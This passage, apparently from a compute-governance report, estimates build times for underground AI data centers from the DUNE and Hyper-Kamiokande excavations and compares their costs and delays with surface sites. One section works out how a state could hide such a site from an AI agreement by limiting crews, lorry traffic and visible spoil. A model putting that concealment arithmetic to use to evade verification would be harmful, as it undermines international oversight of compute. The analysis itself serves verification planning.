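Real projects are slower than the formula suggests. The Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), led by the US government physics laboratory Fermilab, is about 1.5 kilometres down in a former mine. It is a good test because its builders removed almost exactly as much rock as would have to be dug out for a 100-megawatt site with surface plant. *Colossal Caverns* (Gemelli, 2024) gives the total as 309,700 cubic yards, or about 237,000 cubic metres. Two of the caverns are 150 metres long, 20 metres wide and 28 metres high. A third, lower cavern holds equipment.

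Preparation took more than two years. Work on site began in 2019, according to Fermilab's *Excavation of huge caverns for DUNE particle detector is underway*. Crews renovated the mine shaft, upgraded the rock crushers and built a conveyor more than a kilometre long to carry the spoil to an old open pit. They also drilled rock samples and measured the stress in the rock. Kiewit, one of the contractors, reports in *Digging Deep for Science* that everything had to go down on hoists from the 1930s, in a cage of 600 cubic feet (17 cubic metres).

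The excavation contractor arrived underground in 2021. Its crews took their machines apart, lowered the pieces down the shaft and put them back together, which the project manager said took a lot of time. From May to October they bored a ventilation shaft 12 feet (3.7 metres) wide and 1,200 feet (366 metres) high. Slides published by SAME (2023), a society of military engineers, show that the contractor planned to start the first large cavern in October or November.

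By January 2023, crews had removed about 395,000 tons of rock, just under half the total, according to Fermilab's *Excavation of massive underground caverns for DUNE halfway complete*. That work included the connecting tunnels and the tops of all three caverns. Michael Gemelli, who managed the excavation, expected the second half to go much faster. The rate probably rose somewhat, from roughly 8,000 cubic metres a month to 9,400 or more (both figures are derived). The excavation and its concrete floors were complete by February 19, 2024, five years after preparation began. Blasting and removing rock took almost two of those years, according to Fermilab.

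About 30 miners per shift worked at several places at once, yet the site averaged only about 10,000 cubic metres a month during blasting, which is what the formula gives for one and a half headings. One likely reason is that all the rock had to leave through a single shaft. The roof support was also heavy. Gemelli's figures add up to about 101,000 bolts, or one for every 2.3 cubic metres of rock (derived).

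Fit-out then took longer than the blasting. In February 2026, two years after the digging ended, crews were still installing power, ventilation and chilled water (Willhite and Macier, 2026, *LBNF/DUNE-US Project Update*). Gollapinni (2026), in *DUNE*, described the fit-out as complete in May, though some work remains, including a gas pipe due in 2027. The US DOE Office of Science's budget request, *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, gives the formal completion date as the third quarter of 2028.

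DUNE's underground power supply is only 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers can release 7 megawatts of heat. Abilene's builders finished a building with ten times as much power in 16 months. But work on DUNE was much less hurried. Willhite and Macier describe 50–60 workers per shift, usually with two shifts a day, five days a week, while Abilene had 7,000 workers a day.

Installation of the experiment's equipment has also been delayed. When the digging ended, Fermilab expected to start installing detectors later in 2024. By May 2026 the planned start was August, and CERN's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment* reports that crews began assembling the steel frames in early November. Depth explains only part of the delay. The frames came from Spain, and the DOE Office of Science did not plan to approve full construction of the detectors until the second quarter of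 2026. A data center's racks are standard products, so its owner would avoid most of this wait.

### Hyper-Kamiokande as a check

Excavation for the Japanese cavern averaged nearly the same rate, though the cavern is 600 metres underground instead of 1,500 and trucks can drive in. After about a year of surveys, crews started the access tunnel in May 2021 and finished the main cavern on July 31, 2025. They removed 479,000 cubic metres in all, or about 9,400 a month (derived).

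How quickly crews could remove the rock largely determined how fast they could dig the cylinder, according to the University of Tokyo's *Excavation of the Colossal Cavern for Hyper-Kamiokande Completed* (2025). Before digging it, they bored a vertical shaft 3.4 metres wide down the middle so they could drop the broken rock to a tunnel at the bottom, where trucks collected it. They also saved time by blasting at shift changes, when nobody had to stop work and leave.

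The project still finished six months late. In September 2024, engineers found cracks in the sprayed concrete along a weak layer in the wall, and worried that a large block might slide. They stopped digging, put up scaffolding and installed 46 more steel anchors. Digging resumed in January 2025 under stricter rules. Crews could return to the cavern after a blast only once the instruments showed the rock was settling, which they expected to take about two hours. They then had to wait a week before starting the next layer, and could start only if the critical parts of the wall were moving less than 0.1 millimetres a day.

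This happened in rock that Asaoka and colleagues call highly favourable by Japanese standards, so a schedule for a large cavern should include some time for surprises.

| Project | Rock removed | Period | Cubic metres per month (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE | 237,000 m³ | About 23–27 months | 9,000–10,000 |
| Hyper-Kamiokande | 479,000 m³ | 51 months | 9,400 |
| Gjøvik ice hockey hall | 140,000 m³ | 9 months | 16,000 |
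| Jurong Rock Caverns | 3 million m³ | 9 years | 28,000 |
| Baihetan hydropower station | 25 million m³ | 12 years | 170,000 |

The two longest periods include other construction work, so crews at Jurong and Baihetan must have dug faster than these averages at their busiest. The formula gives slightly less than Jurong's average for four headings and 128,000 cubic metres a month for twenty, a rate for which Baihetan is the only precedent. A state that can organize a project like Baihetan could therefore excavate a gigawatt site in two to four years. At DUNE's pace, the same site would take at least 18 years (derived).

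### Which tasks can overlap

Crews can do much of the work in parallel. The University of Tokyo designed the main cavern while crews were digging the tunnels leading to it. At DUNE, crews fixed crane rails to the cavern roofs before digging down to the floors, while the roofs were still easy to reach. DUNE's managers also plan to run the first detector while crews build the second.

A data center divides into separate rooms even more easily. Suppose crews working from twenty headings finish a gigawatt site's caverns in four equal groups, and fitting out each group takes nine months. The first quarter of the computers could start about 19 months after digging begins, a year before the last quarter does (derived). This assumes all twenty crews can work in one quarter of the site at once, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

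Some steps have to happen in order. Crews need an entrance before they can start a cavern, and a supported roof before they can lower the floor. Nobody can work near a face during a blast or until the fumes have cleared. Servers need clean, dry air, so the owner can't install them in a room still full of rock dust. If one cavern is in use while crews blast the next, the owner needs sealed walls between them, limits on vibration and preferably a separate entrance, so that trucks full of spoil don't have to share a tunnel with deliveries of transformers and racks.

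### A new cavern, an old mine and a surface site

The totals below are counted from the start of site work and include 12 months of surveys and preparation for a new cavern, as at Hyper-Kamiokande. Digging takes 14–27 months for 100 megawatts and 23–40 months for a gigawatt. The 14-month figure is based on four headings, and the 27-month figure on DUNE's record. Fitting out the last caverns then takes 9–18 months, which is longer than the five months Epoch AI allows on the surface but shorter than DUNE's two years.

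| Type of site | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 16–24 months | 16–32 months |
| Existing mine | 15–30 months | 22–44 months |
| New cavern | 35–57 months | 44–70 months |

All the underground figures are derived. The mine figures assume 6–12 months of repairs, followed at 100 megawatts by the same fit-out as a cavern, and at a gigawatt by a normal surface schedule. They are the least certain, because nobody has converted a mine at either scale. The Intacture data center in Italy took nearly two and a half years for only 5 megawatts.

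A small new site would take about two to three years, less than the roughly four years Iran needed at Fordow after it restarted work.

Surface sites can also be slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates how long large AI data centers take from project approval to running chips: 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Most of the difference comes from waiting for permits and grid connections. A 100-megawatt cavern dug on a fast schedule would be ready sooner than a typical German surface site, if its builder could get power in time.

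Digging would add little delay if the equipment took about as long to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and large gas turbines take two to three years or more. Surveys and digging for the 100-megawatt site would take 26 months on the fast schedule. On that schedule, a builder who ordered the transformers on the first day might receive them at about the time crews finished the caverns.

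### How secrecy slows the work

Secrecy limits each term in the build-rate formula. A state that wants few people to know about a site will use fewer crews, which means fewer headings. It will also want few entrances and little truck traffic, which limits how much spoil it can remove.

The Sanford Underground Research Facility's *Largest neutrino experiment in the U.S. wins Project of the Year award* reports 1,135,105 hours of work without a serious injury during the DUNE excavation. If those hours cover all the digging, each cubic metre took about 4.8 hours. At that rate, a trusted workforce of 200 people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need about three years to dig a 100-megawatt site with surface plant and 26 years to dig a gigawatt site. Finishing the gigawatt site in 23 months would take about 2,700 people (all derived).

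Lorry traffic is an even tighter limit. Twenty headings would fill about 1,300 lorries a day, and outsiders would notice that many on a remote mountain road. If the state used only 50 lorries a day, it could remove 5,000 cubic metres a month. A 20-megawatt site would then take 16–26 months to dig, a 100-megawatt site four to eight years, and a gigawatt site at least 37 years (all derived).

A site with a place nearby to dump the spoil avoids this limit. DUNE's excavation put only about 20 trucks a week on the road, according to Willhite and Macier, because the conveyor carried the rock to the old pit. Moving that rock by road would have taken about 59,000 loads in trucks like those at Stad (derived). A working mine or a dam project could offer a similar advantage, although a pit filling up could still be visible in satellite images.

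A gigawatt site would also need 4,700 to 9,400 tonnes of explosives (derived), at DUNE's rate of about 2.1 kilograms per cubic metre. An army could supply them without public purchases, but would still have to deliver and store them.

A secret project would probably lose more time than an open one to unexpected problems with the rock. At Hyper-Kamiokande, engineers used drones, laser scans and a detailed computer model to decide when it was safe to continue. A state that could not easily bring in outside specialists might have to stop for longer, or take greater risks with its workers.

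### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt data center in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Excavating a site of that size would cost about $70 million with the plant on the surface, or $140 million with it underground. A one-year delay would therefore cost four to eight times as much as the digging (derived). Even a three-month delay would cost $178 million, more than the digging in either case.

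Even at a high price of $800 per cubic metre, the digging would cost $190–380 million, which is less than the cost of one lost year. Adding waterproofing, blast protection and slower installation to the middle excavation price gives about $450 million, which is also less than the cost of a lost year (all derived).

A new cavern would take roughly one to three and a half years longer to build than a surface site. If each year of delay cost the same, the delay would cost a company between $0.5 billion and $1.9 billion (derived). The delay is a better explanation than the price of excavation for why AI companies haven't dug caverns.

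The estimate comes from a financial model built mostly on public data. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say its trends are more reliable than any single figure. The result suits their argument that democracies should build data centers faster, but it is plausible. A 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at first. A delay postpones that income, and it may also leave borrowed money idle and let competitors get ahead.

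A hidden government site would have no customers, so most of this loss would not apply. But a state might have to obtain its chips before an agreement made them hard to get, and the chips would lose value in storage. Chips for 100 megawatts cost about $2.6 billion. If they are useful for four years, each year in storage wastes about $650 million of their value, slightly more than Carnegie's estimate for a company (derived). The waste would be smaller if the agreement also slowed the development of better chips, because the stored chips would stay useful for longer.

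The state could also dig the cavern before signing the agreement. An empty cavern does not break an agreement about computers, and it does not lose value as quickly as a chip. But the state would have to plan far ahead. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. If China also started a new 100-megawatt cavern then, the computers would begin running about two to four years after the agreement took effect (derived).
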